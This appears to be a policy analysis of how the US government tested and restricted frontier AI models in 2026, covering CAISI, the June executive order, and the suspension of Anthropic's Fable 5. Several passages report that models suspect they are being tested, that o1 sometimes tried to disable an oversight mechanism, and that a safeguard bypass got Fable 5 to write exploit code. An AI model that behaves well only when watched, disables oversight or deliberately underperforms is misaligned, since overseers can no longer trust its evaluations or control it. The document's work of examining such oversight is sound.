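Testing takes time, and a company loses money while it holds back a finished model. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its staff, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon still found a way around one of the safeguards.

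### Models that suspect a test

Alignment evaluations have become much harder to interpret because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its makers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise, for instance by using a password without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes answered that it thought it was being tested.

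The X-ray pictures that TSA inserts to test screeners work because screeners cannot tell them from real luggage. If an AI model identifies a scenario as a test, or even as a possible test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts under observation. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. But if the model identified 960 of those scenarios as possible tests, and the testers trust only the other 40, they can rule out only rates above about 7%.

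That calculation may overstate the problem, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. It may also miss cases where a model suspects a test without writing that down. Tests of ability are less affected. A model might deliberately do badly, but it cannot fake a working attack, so a success is good evidence even if the model suspects a test.

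### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main civilian tester of frontier models in the United States is a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department institute that also runs the public tests of face recognition. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's news page. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after the presidential order that also renamed CDAO.

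Companies work with CAISI voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results. CAISI later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section about those three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

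Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A government technology fund has also lent it $10 million over two years, bringing this year's total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, judges this too little for the tasks the administration has assigned. The $15 million is between a tenth and a quarter of the running costs that the Federation of American Scientists estimated. It would pay for 60 testers at the $250,000 each assumed earlier, with nothing left for computers. The combined ceiling on DOD's four agreements with AI companies in 2025 was more than 50 times CAISI's total for this year. One House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, and a wider draft bill would authorise $100 million.

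CAISI has talented staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as director, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could soften CAISI's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

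In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House about the decision. The ban cannot have covered everything, because NIST's news page lists later assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In October the company Scale, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge models' chemistry risks (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). CAISI's assessments of American models, the ones US agencies are buying, seem to be missing.

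### The June 2026 order

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A public release might follow. He also ruled out requiring a licence to release a model.

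The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define. Classified tests of hacking ability are supposed to determine which models qualify. The table shows how the order and the administration's later actions divided the work.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models are "covered"; it helps develop the classified tests |
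| Treasury Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Lead the design of the tests and the framework together with the NSA |
| NIST, including CAISI | Consulted on the framework; CAISI leads unclassified evaluations |
| White House cyber and science offices | Consulted on the framework; asked OpenAI to limit a release |
| Commerce Department | Applied export controls to Anthropic's models |

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the tests and the framework. They received no new money, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not make clear who has the resources to build the tests. It also warned that voluntary review could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

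### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from accessing them inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

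According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The cause was the report by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit code.

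This evidence comes from the company that wanted its product back, and the government has not published its own evidence. But anyone with the Amazon report could easily check the claim by giving the same prompts to the same models.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it refuses more harmless programming requests. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that assessment, so the public has only Anthropic's account.

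On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored both models the next day, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them.

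Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. The model went first to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and it objected to making this "the long-term default". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

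*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and no longer felt that a request was optional. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute. The export controls avoided that obstacle because the Commerce Department used an existing power.

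### A framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was final. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the framework consists of tests of hacking ability, and that the official did not explain what the tests measure or how the government will report the results. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

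Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework. On 30 October the White House cyber office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office cited exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. It refused despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

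Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass or to hide an ability. But publishing who runs the tests, how long they have and what happens after a bad result would give little help to an attacker. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, could lose access to them, even though the companies themselves publish its findings.

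### The British institute and the outside assessors

The UK AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. ABC News put the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, counting only CAISI's $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year, which is within the range the Federation of American Scientists estimated for an adequate American centre.

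OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. These lists may understate CAISI's work, because the agency could have reported its findings to the White House instead. Still, since the developers' lists of fixes include only the British institute's findings, CAISI's testing is probably having less effect on the products.

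The British institute cannot order a company to do anything either. Its influence comes partly from its connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But it tests mostly American models, and it can test them only while the companies, and perhaps now the US government, allow it.

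Companies also let private organizations test their models. METR, a non-profit, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and found that the model sometimes tried to switch off an oversight mechanism when instructed to put one goal above everything else. OpenAI published the result in its safety document for o1.

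Third-party assessors do not sell the models they test and have no reason to defend an agency's purchases. But they lack classified knowledge, and each company decides which assessors can test its models and can end their access.

### Whether oversight competes with procurement for staff

An agency that cannot find anyone to test a chatbot may also struggle to test a model for dangerous abilities, because both jobs need people who understand how models fail. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was one of the five agencies whose officials told GAO that they had trouble getting experts and evaluating AI. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, made a similar complaint about the interventions in June, saying there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" and calling the approval system "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS). Khan served the rival administration,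 but the lack of new money in the June order supports his criticism.

CAISI has also agreed to support the evaluation of models that GSA offers on its USAi platform, so the same small office is helping civilian agencies buy AI and checking frontier models for threats to national security.

However, scarcity is also a reason to pool testers. On the earlier assumptions, ten people could evaluate every new model on a platform like GenAI.mil in a year. Eleven agencies doing this separately would need 110 people, while a shared centre would need about ten and could pass on its results. Agencies would still have to test the models on their own tasks. So a shortage of testers predicts weak oversight only if the government spreads them across many offices or underfunds the shared centre.

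### Agencies that want the models they check

The NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous enough for early government review. Three days after the June order, Trump told the defence and intelligence agencies to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". The June order also requires DHS to help other agencies get these models for cyber defence. An official who has to spread a model quickly has less reason to look hard for its faults, much as rewarding adoption drew staff away from evaluation in the earlier example.

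An agency that uses a model won't necessarily be lenient in overseeing it, though. Under the framework, the government gets a model before the trusted partners do, so an agency could keep using a model while delaying everyone else's access. The delay would mostly hurt other people, so the agency might restrict access too much rather than too little.

DOD's dispute with Anthropic is a clear case of a government punishing a supplier for limiting how its product can be used. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, DOD labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank.

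Besides the accountability of elected leaders, DOD has another serious argument: a commander who relies on a model, as Central Command did with Claude in Iran, has reason to worry that its maker might forbid a use in the middle of a war. Anthropic held that it could sell its models for some purposes and refuse others, as suppliers normally can when they write contracts. If DOD dislikes the terms, it can buy from someone else, and it already has agreements with several of Anthropic's competitors.

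The designation went further than a decision not to buy. The dispute had been running in two federal courts, so the August ruling against the designation may not end it.

A department that both buys and tests AI models can use one role to apply pressure in the other. If the government may blacklist a company for saying that its model should not control a weapon, the company has a reason to be less frank when the same government asks about the model's weaknesses. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic.

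Whether the quarrel caused the June withdrawal is less clear. Some reports attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which suggests that the hostility had reached the office that tests models. But Commerce, not DOD, imposed the controls and lifted them within three weeks, and the White House also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. Outsiders could tell whether the quarrel was a motive only if the government published its evidence.

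CAISI seems suited to independent testing because it has no chatbots of its own to defend, but it promotes the companies it tests. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and asks it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI also has no law protecting its independence, and even DOT&E, whose independence Congress wrote into law, lost most of its staff. House members have proposed giving CAISI a legal basis and studying a move out of NIST, but the more ambitious of the two bills has not been introduced.

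Security agencies know about threats that CAISI does not, and no arrangement can work without them, but they do not have to make the final judgement. The NSA could write the secret test questions, and an office that uses none of the models could run them and decide whether the result meets a limit set in advance. Britain comes close to this by putting a former GCHQ official in charge of a civilian institute.

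### How much feedback rare disasters give

AI-assisted chemical attacks would be so rare that years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as years without a bombing are weak evidence that airport screening works. An overseer could therefore do its job badly for a long time before anyone noticed.

Hacking attempts are common, and investigators can often trace them. A few days before the White House finished its framework, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. People also constantly look for ways around safeguards, and Anthropic has opened a programme to collect those that security researchers find in Fable 5. Overseers can count these small failures long before a disaster.

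The order sets up tests of hacking ability, the danger on which overseers already get the most feedback. They get far less on biological and chemical weapons, so deliberate testing matters more there. CAISI, which has $15 million, is mainly responsible for those tests.

### What the June withdrawal showed

In June, the government got Anthropic to withdraw a product three days after its release. Anthropic, which said hundreds of millions of people had the product, complied the same evening. British police chiefs, by contrast, could not keep a match threshold in place for two months. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

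The government was far better able to stop the product than to judge the danger. The warning came from a private company's researchers. When Commerce sent its letter, the agencies had not yet produced the tests that would define a covered model and still had seven weeks to do so. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. A rule about users' nationality also fitted the problem badly, because an American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign one.

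Suspending a model before testing it can be defended. An official who hears that a model may help attackers, and who cannot check quickly, does less damage by suspending it for three weeks than by leaving a dangerous model in use. The government may also have had classified evidence that it could not share with Anthropic. But a suspension is meant to give time for a test, and Lutnick cited only promises about future conduct, and no test result, as reasons for ending this one. The government's authority to suspend models had outgrown its capacity to test them, and CAISI, which held the capacity that did exist, had no formal part in the decision.

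Officials also lacked a scale for rating the severity of a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one with four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because older models could do the same things.

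The companies have a stake in how the scale works, and the first criterion has a flaw that favours them. It compares a model with whatever else is available, so if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them ever scores highly. To avoid this, a government would have to set some of its limits in absolute terms, such as whether a model can break into a standard network without human help, and it would need its own testers to test models against them.
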